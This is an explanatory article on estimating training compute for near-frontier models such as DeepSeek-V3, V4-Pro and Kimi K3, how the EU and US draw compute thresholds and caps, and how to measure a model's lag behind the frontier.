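# Frontier-competitive language models trained with under 10^25 FLOP

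## The 10^25 FLOP line and why it matters which models fall below it

Large language models are programs that predict text, and developers train them by running an enormous amount of arithmetic on specialised chips. Each addition or multiplication counts as one floating-point operation, or FLOP, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to produce it. Since 2023, lawmakers and campaigners have used 10^25 FLOP, or ten trillion trillion operations, to separate ordinary models from those that might do harm on a large scale. The European Union wrote this threshold into its AI Act. Several groups that fear people will lose control of AI have proposed limits near it, some of which would ban larger training runs.

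The line makes sense only if the most capable models are also the ones trained with the most compute. That was roughly true for some years. Then, in December 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, which performed close to the best systems of its day but was trained with about 3×10^24 FLOP, less than a third of the line. How well any rule based on 10^25 FLOP works depends heavily on whether such models are rare or common.

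### What training compute buys

A language model is a very long calculation whose adjustable constants, called parameters, start out as random numbers. Current models have billions of parameters, and the largest have more than a trillion. Text enters the calculation as tokens, chunks that average about three quarters of an English word. In pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage of training, the model is given a stretch of text and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program then shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the actual next token more likely, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. Training compute grows with the number of tokens and with the number of parameters used to process each one. Some models use only some of their parameters for each token, which reduces the compute needed and is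 very important for models under the line.

Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. It includes both fine-tuning on worked examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and the training program reinforces whatever led to the good ones. Post-training turns the text predictor produced by pretraining into a model that follows instructions and works through problems.

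The score in pretraining is the loss. For each token it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, and developers average it over text that the model has not trained on. A model that gives the right token a probability of one in four has a loss of ln 4, about 1.39. At one in two the loss is 0.69. Jared Kaplan and colleagues found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that the loss falls along a smooth curve as training compute grows. For models of well-chosen size, their fit was

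L(C) ≈ (C₀ / C)^0.05

where C is the training compute and C₀ a constant. The exponent is small, so progress is expensive: ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, which takes off about 11%. The next 11% costs another factor of ten. Later fits add a floor below which no amount of compute will push the loss, since nobody can predict text perfectly.

Researchers have not settled why the curve is so regular. One common explanation is that patterns in language differ hugely in frequency. A small training run is enough to learn spelling and everyday grammar, which appear in every sentence. An obscure fact or an unusual form of argument may appear once in a million sentences. Learning it takes more text and more parameters, and improves the average prediction by less. Over a great many such patterns, each rarer than the last, the gains shrink smoothly.

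Whatever its cause, this regularity lets a company train a handful of small models, fit the curve, and forecast the loss of a model a hundred times larger before paying to train it. Lawmakers would like to predict danger from compute in the same way, but that works much less well. The problem appears in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, a note from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence. Loss doesn't directly measure what a model can do. Inferring from a loss of 1.8 that a model can write a working exploit requires a further link, usually through benchmark scores, and the benchmark must resemble the real task, which is notoriously hard to arrange.

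The scaling law also holds only while the training method and data quality stay fixed. A developer who improves either one can reach the same loss with less compute. MIRI cites an estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues (2024) that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by about a factor of three each year, and adds that more recent data point to a faster decline. Even at the estimated rate, a result that took 10^25 FLOP in one year would take about 1.1×10^24 two years later. The scaling law therefore supports the claim that, of two models made in the same way at the same time, the one trained with more compute will usually be better, but it doesn't support using a fixed amount of compute as a lasting mark of capability.

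### How much 10^25 FLOP is

Take 1,000 of Nvidia's H100, the standard chip for training large models in 2023 and 2024. Its peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic is 989 trillion operations a second, the figure that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's draft treaty, use as their yardstick. No training run reaches the peak, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. The share a run does achieve is its utilization, and 40% is an ordinary value. Then:

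1,000 × 9.89×10^14 × 0.4 ≈ 3.96×10^17 FLOP each second

10^25 ÷ 3.96×10^17 ≈ 2.5×10^7 seconds ≈ 293 days

That is between nine and ten months. With 10,000 chips at the same utilization it would be about a month.

Some published figures are shorter, and the difference lies in the assumed utilization. MIRI calculates that 16 H100s would need 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP. Scaled up to 1,000 chips and 10^25 FLOP, that comes to 117 days, which is what one gets at 100% of the 16-bit peak. (Half of the chip's peak in 8-bit arithmetic, which is twice as fast, gives the same answer.)

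Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, so buying 1,000 would cost about $31 million. Renting is cheaper. MIRI estimates that a run of 10^24 FLOP costs around $1 million, which implies about $10 million for 10^25. Many start-ups and almost any government could afford that.

The research group Epoch AI estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, took 2.1×10^25 FLOP, and that Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, from 2024, took 3.8×10^25. The start-up Inflection reported almost exactly 10^25 for its Inflection-2. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B was just below the line, at 7.9×10^24. By about the middle of 2025, Epoch AI had found 33 models above the line and another 22 that it thought were below but could not confidently rule out. Many developers publish neither the size of their models nor the amount of training data, so outsiders often have to infer the compute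 from benchmark scores. Those estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which is easily enough to put a model near 10^25 on the wrong side of the line.

### Reporting thresholds

The laws now in force use compute as a reporting threshold. Developers may still train models above it, but they take on duties such as testing and disclosure. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, treats this as the proper use of compute, as a first filter that picks out the models deserving a closer look. The reasons for filtering by compute are largely practical. A developer can estimate training compute before the run begins, and an outsider with access to the chips can check the estimate, whereas nobody can measure a model's capabilities until it exists.

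Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk. Its provider must notify the Commission, evaluate the model and test it against attack, assess and reduce the risks it poses to the Union, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft. These duties have applied since August 2025. A provider may try to rebut the presumption by showing that its model carries no such risk. The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk on other grounds, such as its capabilities or number of users. It can change the threshold without a full vote of Parliament, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) recommends this flexibility to other regulators. Separate EU rules define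 what counts toward a model's training compute.

American lawmakers have mostly chosen a threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, uses that figure and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. New York's RAISE Act uses it too, as did the AI Diffusion Framework, a set of export rules that the Biden administration issued in its last days and the next administration dropped. In 2026, however, a dispute arose over an American threshold at 10^25. A model trained with 3×10^25 FLOP is therefore presumed to pose systemic risk under EU law but falls outside the frontier category in California and New York. DeepSeek-V3 is below the threshold in all three jurisdictions.

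Most of the worry about these thresholds has concerned the models above them, because compute budgets grow quickly and a fixed threshold covers more models each year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecast between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a median of 165. It extrapolated from the growth in total AI compute and from how developers had divided their training compute among models of different sizes. For 10^26 FLOP, which no known model had reached before xAI's Grok-3 in February 2025, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models by the start of 2027 and over 200 by 2030. That many models may well create more paperwork than a regulator can handle, so Kumar and Manning also tried a moving threshold that covers any model within a factor of ten of the largest training run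 so far. It would cover a steady 14 to 16 models a year.

A threshold that rises with the largest training runs eases the regulator's burden, but a developer who reaches high capability with little compute then falls even further below it.

### Compute caps

A compute cap forbids training above a set amount of compute, whereas a regulatory threshold only adds requirements. *Taking control* (2023), a paper on extinction risk by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, combines the two. Under its proposal, development is unrestricted below a "danger threshold", regulated between that and a higher "moratorium threshold", and prohibited above the second. Miotti and Wasil proposed to start the moratorium at 10^24 FLOP because, they argued, the vast majority of AI development needed far less.

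Missing a dangerous model is a more serious failure for a compute cap than for a reporting threshold. When a dangerous model falls below a reporting threshold, a regulator can still designate it or lower the threshold, as in the EU. A cap that allows a dangerous model has failed at its only purpose, while still forbidding larger runs, including harmless ones. Advocates of caps have to choose a number with this in mind, and their proposals differ by a factor of a thousand.

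Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, argues that the gravest risks come from systems that combine high capability, broad generality and the freedom to act on their own. He wants developers to build "Tool AI" instead, meaning systems that lack at least one of these properties or have it under guaranteed control. In *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, he calls for developers to report all models above 10^25 FLOP and for hard limits of 10^27 FLOP on training and 10^20 operations per second on running a system. He does not expect the training cap to restrict AI to tools. He writes that compute is a stand-in for capability, and capability for risk, so a compute limit is unlikely to prevent disruptive general AI unless it is "quite low". He intends the 10^27 cap to stop a runaway to superintelligence, and relies on licensing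 and strict legal liability, which would fall hardest on systems with all three properties, to steer developers towards tools.

Keep the Future Human also defines training compute more broadly than most, including data preparation and fine-tuning. Where one model's output feeds into another, the earlier model's compute counts too, back to the point where a human significantly changed the material. A small model trained on a large model's answers could therefore have a very large total under this definition, even if its total is small by the usual count.

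MIRI's draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, is much stricter. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require advance approval from American and Chinese inspectors for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Smaller runs would need no approval. People could keep using existing models but could not add more than 10^23 FLOP of post-training to them. They deliberately set the cap slightly below the compute used to train near-frontier models such as DeepSeek-V3, because they expected a year or two to pass before any such treaty took effect and wanted a margin for better methods developed in the meantime. The treaty would also restrict research into new training methods, which would otherwise make more capable models possible under the same cap each year. MIRI acknowledges that the number is a gamble because nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence would take.

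*A Narrow Path*, a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, aims to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years, first through national laws and then through international institutions. ControlAI's policy brief for American lawmakers proposes three tiers of licence, the first of which covers training any model with more than 10^25 FLOP. A version of the brief not tied to one country includes the same training licence and describes a second, for cloud providers and data centres that run more than 10^17 operations a second, the capacity of only about a hundred H100s. These licences would allow training above 10^25 FLOP under certain conditions. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which compares eight proposals, describes the plan by ControlAI's founder, Miotti, and his colleagues as regulating training from 10^25 FLOP and capping it at 10^27.

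A few proposals set limits closer to 10^25 FLOP. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of draft treaties, describes one by Tolga Bilge that would reserve training above 10^23 FLOP for a joint international laboratory and ban all training above 2.5×10^25. Al Ramiah and colleagues, who want a "pause button" for AI built into the chip supply, mention 10^25 as an initial ceiling that would bring "higher scrutiny" on anyone who crossed it. Even specialists can easily blur the difference between a reporting threshold and a cap. This ceiling sounds like a reporting threshold, but Koopmanschap and Barten list it as a cap in their comparison, and Koopmanschap is an author of both papers.

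| Proposal | Restrictions begin | Training forbidden above | Time to reach the cap on 1,000 H100s at 40% utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Taking control* | at a lower "danger threshold" | 10^24 FLOP | 29 days |
| Scher and colleagues (MIRI) | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 29 days |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues, as a cap | – | 10^25 FLOP | 293 days |
| Bilge, in *International Agreements on AI Safety* | 10^23 FLOP | 2.5×10^25 FLOP | 2 years |
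| Aguirre, in Keep the Future Human | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | 80 years |
| Miotti and colleagues, in Koopmanschap and Barten | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | 80 years |

On this scale, 10^25 FLOP is ten times the strictest caps and a hundredth of the loosest. A cap at 10^27 would allow more than 300 times the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3. A cap at 10^24 would have ruled out that model, along with two others that Scher and colleagues also place near the frontier of 2025, DeepSeek-R1 at about 4×10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5×10^24. A cap at 10^25 would have allowed all three but forbidden GPT-4, which used twice the permitted compute, came out 21 months before DeepSeek-V3, and does worse than it on most standard tests. If models under the line already do most of what the best ones do, it is unclear what a cap there would achieve.

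## Counting a model's training compute

Outsiders can often calculate a model's training compute from figures the developer publishes. They can multiply the model's size by the amount of text it processed, or multiply the number of chips by how long they ran and the speed they reached. DeepSeek published enough about DeepSeek-V3 for both calculations, and the results agree. It is harder to tell whether two models from 2026 fall under 10^25 FLOP. The estimate for DeepSeek-V4-Pro is within a few per cent of that threshold, and Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind Kimi K3, has not disclosed how much text it used.

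### Parameters times tokens

The first method needs only two numbers:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and D is the number of tokens it processes in training.

The 6 is the number of FLOP that training takes per parameter for each token. Nearly all of a model's parameters sit in matrices, which are grids of numbers. In the forward pass, in which the model makes its prediction, each parameter is multiplied by an incoming number and the product is added to a running sum, which takes 2 FLOP. The backward pass then starts from the error in the prediction and works back through the layers to calculate how each parameter should change. At each layer it takes two more matrix multiplications of the same size. One calculates how the error depends on the numbers that entered the layer, so that the pass can continue to the layer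 before, and the other calculates how the error depends on the layer's own parameters. Together they add 4 FLOP per parameter, for a total of 6. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists the same three multiplications. Changing the parameters also takes some arithmetic, but this happens only once per batch, so it adds little per token. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives a maximum batch size of 94 million tokens for V4-Pro.

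DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that it sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, or experts. It has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion of them for any one token. The others do no arithmetic on that token, so N is the number of active parameters. DeepSeek pretrained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37×10^9 × 14.8×10^12 ≈ 3.3×10^24 FLOP

The largest computation the formula leaves out is usually attention, the step in which a model compares each token with the ones before it. The compute this takes depends on the length of the text in view, called the context, as well as on the number of parameters. Kaplan and colleagues, who used the same formula in their work on scaling laws, gave a rule for when attention can be ignored in a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. The context should be much shorter than twelve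 times the model's width, which is the length of the list of numbers that represents a token. V4-Pro has a width of 7,168, and twelve times that is about 86,000. DeepSeek began training it with contexts of about 4,000 tokens, where the missing attention is about 5% of the total by this rule. By the end of training, the contexts had grown to a million tokens. Ordinary attention would then have taken more than ten times as much compute as everything else, but DeepSeek used forms of attention that need less.

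V3 and V4-Pro also learn to predict one token further ahead than usual, through an extra module that the formula ignores. In V4-Pro, the module adds one block of layers to the existing 61 and a second pass through the output layer, which probably increases training compute by a few per cent. The formula also ignores recomputation, in which a training program saves memory by discarding intermediate results from the forward pass and calculating them again when the backward pass needs them. Recomputing everything would require a second forward pass, raising the total from 6 to 8 FLOP per parameter. In V3, DeepSeek recomputed only some steps that take little compute.

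### Chips times time

The second method starts from the hardware:

C = number of chips × seconds × peak speed × utilization

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia altered to comply with American export rules. According to DeepSeek's engineers in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), the H800 has slower links between chips, at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 900, and is slower at 64-bit arithmetic, which language models don't need. The H100's peak of 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second therefore also applies to the H800.

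Pretraining took 2.664 million chip hours (9.59×10^9 chip seconds), or 54 days on the whole cluster. The utilization is missing, and assuming a value is risky because any error in it changes the compute estimate by the same proportion. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how developers should count compute under the AI Act, use 50% in their worked examples. For V3, that would give 4.7×10^24 FLOP, 44% more than the first method.

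With V3 one can instead work backwards and ask what speed the chips must have reached:

3.29×10^24 FLOP ÷ 9.59×10^9 chip seconds ≈ 3.43×10^14 FLOP per chip per second

This is 343 trillion operations a second, or 35% of the 16-bit peak. DeepSeek did most of the matrix multiplications in 8-bit arithmetic, which has twice the peak speed, so the chips reached about 17% of that. Both percentages are believable, which is good evidence that the reported hours and tokens describe the same run, although DeepSeek supplied both figures. A percentage above 100% would have meant that DeepSeek had understated its hours or overstated its tokens.

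*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) contains a similar check in the other direction. Its general formulas give 2.9×10^24 FLOP and about 2.5 million chip hours for V3, compared with a reported total of 2.8 million chip hours. Most of the shortfall is probably because the calculation uses 13.4 trillion tokens, a figure based on a common rule of thumb, instead of V3's actual token count.

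The chip hours also confirm that V3's training compute was below 10^25 FLOP. After pretraining, DeepSeek used another 119,000 chip hours to extend V3's context length and 5,000 for post-training. At the same speed as pretraining, the whole run comes to about 3.4×10^24 FLOP. Even if every chip had worked at its full 16-bit peak for all 2.788 million hours, the total would have been 9.9×10^24. To exceed 10^25, DeepSeek would have needed more than half of the 8-bit peak, about three times the speed that V3's token count implies.

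### Two models near the line

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which DeepSeek places three to six months behind the best models on reasoning tasks, has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active. DeepSeek pretrained it on 33 trillion tokens:

6 × 49×10^9 × 33×10^12 ≈ 9.7×10^24 FLOP

The result is 3% below 10^25 FLOP, which is too close to establish that training stayed under the threshold. The inputs are rounded, and rounding alone allows anything from 9.5×10^24 to just under 10^25. The extra prediction module or the attention over long contexts could add enough compute to reach the threshold. So could repeated work, since the loss sometimes jumped during training and DeepSeek had to return to an earlier state of the model. Chip hours would include the abandoned steps, but the token count may not.

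This count covers only pretraining. V4-Pro's pretraining used 3×10^23 FLOP less than the 10^25 threshold. That difference is enough to train the model on about a trillion more tokens, or to generate about three trillion tokens, since generation requires only a forward pass while training also requires a backward pass.

Post-training could easily fill that gap today, though it would not have two years ago. V3's post-training took 5,000 chip hours, 0.2% of the time spent on pretraining. A year later, DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) that its post-training budget was more than 10% of the cost of pretraining. It argued that open-weight models did worse on hard tasks partly because their developers had spent too little on post-training. If V4-Pro's post-training also took a tenth of its pretraining compute, the model's total is 1.07×10^25 FLOP, above the 10^25 threshold.

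DeepSeek reported post-training's share in terms of cost, which may overstate its share of the FLOP. Much of reinforcement learning involves generating answers one token at a time, and chips spend more of that time waiting for data from memory. They may therefore perform far fewer operations in an hour of post-training than in an hour of pretraining. If they performed only a third as many, a tenth of the pretraining cost would correspond to 3.3% of the pretraining FLOP, just enough to bring V4-Pro's total to 10^25. V4-Pro probably used slightly more than that, but nobody outside DeepSeek can be sure.

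With Kimi K3, released in July 2026, the problem is a missing number. Moonshot's technical report gives 2.78 trillion parameters in total and 104.2 billion active, more than twice as many active as V4-Pro, as *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* points out. The number of training tokens is unknown, so the useful question is how many tokens would take K3 to the line:

10^25 ÷ (6 × 104.2×10^9) ≈ 16 trillion tokens

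Moonshot trained K3's predecessor, K2, on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to *Kimi K2* (2025). The same amount would put K3 at 9.7×10^24 FLOP. But K3 has more active parameters than K2, which had 32 billion, and developers usually train larger models on more text. DeepSeek used 32 to 33 trillion tokens for both of its V4 models. With 33 trillion, K3 would have taken 2.1×10^25 FLOP. K3 more likely than not took over 10^25 FLOP, even before post-training.

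The hardware method doesn't help much with Kimi K3. 华尔街见闻's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, an explainer on a Chinese financial news site, notes that Moonshot has not disclosed the number or type of chips or the hours they ran. It guesses that the company has several thousand chips equivalent to the H100 generation. At 40% utilization, 5,000 such chips would reach 10^25 FLOP in about two months, roughly as long as DeepSeek spent on V3, so K3's total could be above or below 10^25.

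K3 also shows that a reasonable guess can be badly wrong. Before Moonshot disclosed the model's active parameter count, *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* estimated it at 50 billion. With that many active parameters, K3 could have trained on 33 trillion tokens before reaching 10^25 FLOP, twice as many as the disclosed count allows.

### What the European Union counts

Whether a model this close to 10^25 FLOP falls under the threshold depends on which operations count. The European Commission's guidelines are the most detailed official attempt to decide this. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the guidelines are not law and that only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of the AI Act, but that the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

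The general rule is that a developer should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. The European Commission then gives examples on both sides:

| Counted | Not counted |
|---|---|
| Pretraining, fine-tuning and anything else that directly updates the model's parameters | Evaluations and tests of how the model stands up to attack |
| Generating synthetic training data that is not public, including samples the developer throws away | Generating synthetic data that is publicly available |
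| Training any existing weights that the developer merges into the model or starts from | Training a teacher model whose outputs the new model learns from |
| | Training helper models, such as the reward models that grade answers in reinforcement learning |
| | Exploratory research, and synthetic-data experiments whose results the developer discards |
| | Recomputation to save memory |

An 8-bit operation counts the same as a 16-bit one, so the lower precision that made V3 faster to train earns no discount.

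The rule on discarded samples can change the total substantially. In the European Commission's example, a model generates 100 answers and the developer trains it on the best ten. All 100 count, because the developer needed them to find the ten. Generation takes 2 FLOP per parameter for each token and training takes 6, so if the answers are of equal length, generating all 100 uses more than three times as much compute as training on the ten. Leaving out the 90 rejected answers would cut the total by about 70%. Some in the industry want to drop the whole requirement to count synthetic data. They argue that much of this data never reaches the final training mix and that the compute used to produce it is a poor guide to the finished model. The first point is true, but selecting the best samples is often what makes the remaining data valuable.

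The European Commission counts everything a developer does to a model after the start of its large pretraining run as part of the same model. DeepSeek built V3.2 by training a version of V3.1, itself a descendant of V3, on a further 946 billion tokens, which comes to 2.1×10^23 FLOP. Adding V3's original pretraining, and post-training at a tenth of the compute of that pretraining, brings the total to about 3.8×10^24 FLOP, plus whatever compute DeepSeek used on V3.1 in between. V3.2 is still well below the 10^25 threshold, but a developer that keeps extending a model this way could eventually cross it without another large pretraining run.

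The hardest question in counting V4-Pro's compute is whether to include the training of its teacher models. DeepSeek first used reinforcement learning to train separate specialists in areas such as mathematics and programming, then trained a single model to imitate them all. The exclusion for teacher models covers their training even when the teacher and the student are the same model. Read literally, it removes the specialists' reinforcement learning from V4-Pro's total, and that may be most of its post-training. But the specialists start from V4-Pro's own pretrained weights and their training clearly contributed to its capabilities, so under the general rule DeepSeek should count that compute. The guidelines don't resolve this conflict. Since V4-Pro is only 3% below the threshold before post-training, a lawyer could argue either way about whether it crosses it.

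The European Commission accepts a compute estimate that is accurate to within 30%, provided the developer documents the method and assumptions. For a model trained with 9.7×10^24 FLOP, that allows estimates from 6.8×10^24 to 1.3×10^25. A developer must make a first estimate before the large pretraining run begins, track the total afterwards, and notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model has crossed or will cross the 10^25 FLOP threshold.

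Different rules apply when another company modifies the model. That company normally becomes the modified model's provider, and so responsible for it, only if it adds more than a third of the compute used for the original. A model just below 10^25 FLOP can therefore be taken past that threshold without anyone having to report it. For example, an outside company could take V4-Pro past 10^25 FLOP by adding a tenth to its pretraining compute, which is far less than a third. DeepSeek would not be responsible for the modified model, and the outside company would not count as its provider. The Commission could still designate the model as posing systemic risk on other grounds.

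These borderline cases would disappear if the threshold moved. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that, by April 2026, experts and several EU governments had urged the Commission to update it. Tens of models were likely to cross the threshold within months, and the Commission had not committed to a change.

### What the $5.6 million paid for

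The best-known number about V3 is its price of $5.576 million, which DeepSeek calculated by multiplying its 2.788 million chip hours by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* states in the same passage that this figure excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data", but many people took it to be the cost of creating the model. An ablation experiment is a training run in which researchers remove or change one part of a method to see how much it contributes.

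These experiments take substantial compute. To check that 8-bit arithmetic did no harm, DeepSeek trained 8-bit and 16-bit versions of models at two sizes, each on about a trillion tokens. The larger size was similar to DeepSeek-V2, which has about 21 billion active parameters. Testing this one design choice at the larger size took two runs totaling roughly 2.5×10^23 FLOP, or 8% of V3's pretraining compute.

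The figure also leaves out salaries, the price of the chips, and the cost of training the model in DeepSeek's R1 series from which V3 learned some of its reasoning. At MIRI's assumed price of $500,000 for 16 H100s, a cluster of 2,048 chips would cost about $64 million.

*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, cites V3's $5.576 million as an example of the single dollar figures that developers like to publish. The Olmo team preferred to report how long the work took, which it considered more representative. The price of one successful run leaves out work such as the team's repeated runs of each post-training stage and the good deal of compute it spent evaluating intermediate versions of the model. The team repeated each stage with different settings because there is little theory to predict which will work.

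Others have made the opposite mistake of dismissing the $5.6 million as an outsider's guess, though it appears in a table in DeepSeek's report. In a test described in *DeepResearchEval* (2026), an AI fact-checker called the figure a "community-derived estimate" that did not come from the report. The human annotator marked the fact-checker's verdict on the whole statement as right.

The $5.6 million is a credible cost for V3's final training run, since the GPU-hours behind it match the compute arithmetic, but it leaves out the rest of V3's development. Comparisons with a rival model should use the same basis for both, because comparing the cost of DeepSeek's final run with another company's whole research budget makes DeepSeek look many times more efficient than it was.

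A model's FLOP count also depends on whether it covers the whole project or only the final training run. The whole-project total for DeepSeek-V3 would exceed 10^25 FLOP if its experiments, failed runs and teacher models used about twice as much compute as the final run, but DeepSeek has not published enough to tell. The EU's rules would exclude most of that additional compute because it contributed only through what the researchers learned. Aguirre's broader definition in Keep the Future Human would include at least the teacher models' share.

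### A checklist of errors

Before relying on a figure for training compute, it is worth checking for these mistakes:

- Using total instead of active parameters. For V3 this gives 6.0×10^25 FLOP, 18 times too much. The formula printed in the EU guidelines makes the mistake easy, because it uses the total number of parameters, but it applies only to dense models.
- Using the size of the dataset instead of the number of tokens processed. In one of the European Commission's examples, a developer trained a model on 61 billion tokens 164 times over, so D is 10 trillion.
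- Misreading units. The statement that the fact-checker examined in *DeepResearchEval* put V3 at "2,788M" chip hours, a thousand times too many. Forgetting to convert hours to seconds makes the result 3,600 times too small.
- Combining a utilization figure for one precision with the peak speed for another. For V3, 35% of the 8-bit peak gives double the right answer.
- Taking a utilization figure that includes recomputation. This can inflate the total by up to a third.
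- Ignoring attention when the contexts are long. A footnote in the EU guidelines states Kaplan's rule in terms of the number of parameters instead of the model's width, and practically every language model would pass that version.
- Counting only the latest stage. V3.2's continued pretraining took 2.1×10^23 FLOP, but it built on weights that had already cost over fifteen times as much.
- Counting shared pretraining more than once. DeepSeek's specialists for V3.2 all started from the same base model, so adding up their full totals would repeat its compute for each of them.
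- Treating a share of cost or chip hours as the same share of FLOP.
- Placing a model on one side of the line by a margin smaller than the rounding in its published figures, as with V4-Pro.

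## Judging whether a model keeps up with the frontier

Whether DeepSeek-V3 kept up with the best systems depends on the date and the measure. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number, Epoch AI (2026) gives V3 a score of 133 at its release in December 2024. OpenAI's November 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 129. But OpenAI's o1, which works through a problem at length before answering, had come out nine days before V3 and scored 143. V3 was therefore about level with the best models that answered straight away, but well behind the best model of any kind. By April 2026 the top score had risen to 159, and V3 was no longer competitive.

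A model is frontier-competitive if, at release, it performs at least as well as the best model that was publicly available a stated number of months earlier. The term means little unless that number is given. The comparison covers only public models because outsiders can't test the others. Developers may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

Keeping pace with the frontier is different from reaching a fixed level of ability. V3 is far behind the frontier today, but it can still do everything it could do in 2024. A reporting threshold meant to pick out the most advanced models depends on where the frontier is. But a compute cap meant to prevent a particular harm, such as automated break-ins to computer networks, depends on a fixed level of ability, because a model that reaches that level remains just as dangerous after better models appear.

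### Single tests

The simplest measure is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a marking scheme. For years the usual one was MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in subjects from history to genetics. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that GPT-3 scored 43.9% when MMLU appeared in 2020, and GPT-4 reached 86.4% in 2023. Progress then slowed sharply, with GPT-4.1 scoring 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93% without cheating. Researchers call a test in this state saturated, and developers have stopped reporting MMLU scores.

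Every good model looks competitive on a saturated test, and how competitive a model looks also depends on which rival it is compared with. The research firm SemiAnalysis compared open and closed models on the standard tests of each period. It scaled the scores so that the best result on each test was 100, then averaged them. DeepSeek-V3 scored 94.1, nearly tied with GPT-4o at 95.5. On Epoch AI's scale, however, V3 was ten points behind o1.

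### Combined scales

Combined scales get around saturation by linking easy tests to hard ones. The usual method comes from school examinations and goes by the name of item response theory. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, uses the simplest version in its evaluations. Each model has a capability θ, each question has a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model answers the question correctly is

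p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model has a 50% chance of solving a question when its capability θ equals the question's difficulty δ. The chance rises to 73% when capability is one unit higher than difficulty, and to 88% when it is two units higher. A fitting program takes a table of which models solved which questions and adjusts every θ and δ until the predicted chances match the table as closely as possible. Two models can be compared even if they were tested on different questions, as long as results from other models link those questions.

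CAISI converts θ to a scale like that of chess ratings, on which a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. It gave DeepSeek-V4-Pro 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 1,260. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve 93% of the tasks that V4-Pro has an even chance of solving.

Epoch AI fits a similar curve to scores on whole benchmarks, and gives each benchmark a slope as well as a difficulty because scores climb faster on some tests than on others. It fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another widely quoted scale, simply averages scores on a set of current tests. The set changes from version to version, so scores from different versions can't be compared.

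Each of these scales reduces a model's performance to one number. V4-Pro scored within three percentage points of GPT-5.5 on each of CAISI's three mathematics tests but trailed it by 39 percentage points on hacking challenges. CAISI combines these results into V4-Pro's overall score of 800 by giving equal weight to each of five domains, and different weights would produce a different score.

### From a score gap to a lag

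Few people can say whether 31 points on an index is a lot, so analysts convert gaps into months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, did this on 3 December 2026 with Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which keeps a common scale over time. The best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best open-weight model, meaning one whose parameters anyone can download, was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro at 337. The calculation then looks back for the first day on which any public closed model had scored at least 337. That was 1 September, with Claude Fable 5.1:

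3 December − 1 September = 93 days

Moonshot had released the weights on 4 November, when the lag was only 64 days. Neither model changed in between. A lag grows by a day each day until a better open model comes out, so a lag measured at release will usually be shorter than one measured on an ordinary day.

The frontier also rises in steps, so a small difference in score can change a model's lag by months. GLM-5.1, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in April 2026, scored 149.94 on Epoch AI's index. GPT-5 had reached 150.00 eight months earlier. With a tenth of a point more, GLM-5.1 would have passed GPT-5, and its lag would have been at least two months shorter. Measurement error is far larger than that. The confidence interval for Kimi K2.6, also from April, runs from 148 to 159, which is from slightly below GPT-5's score to the score of the best model then available.

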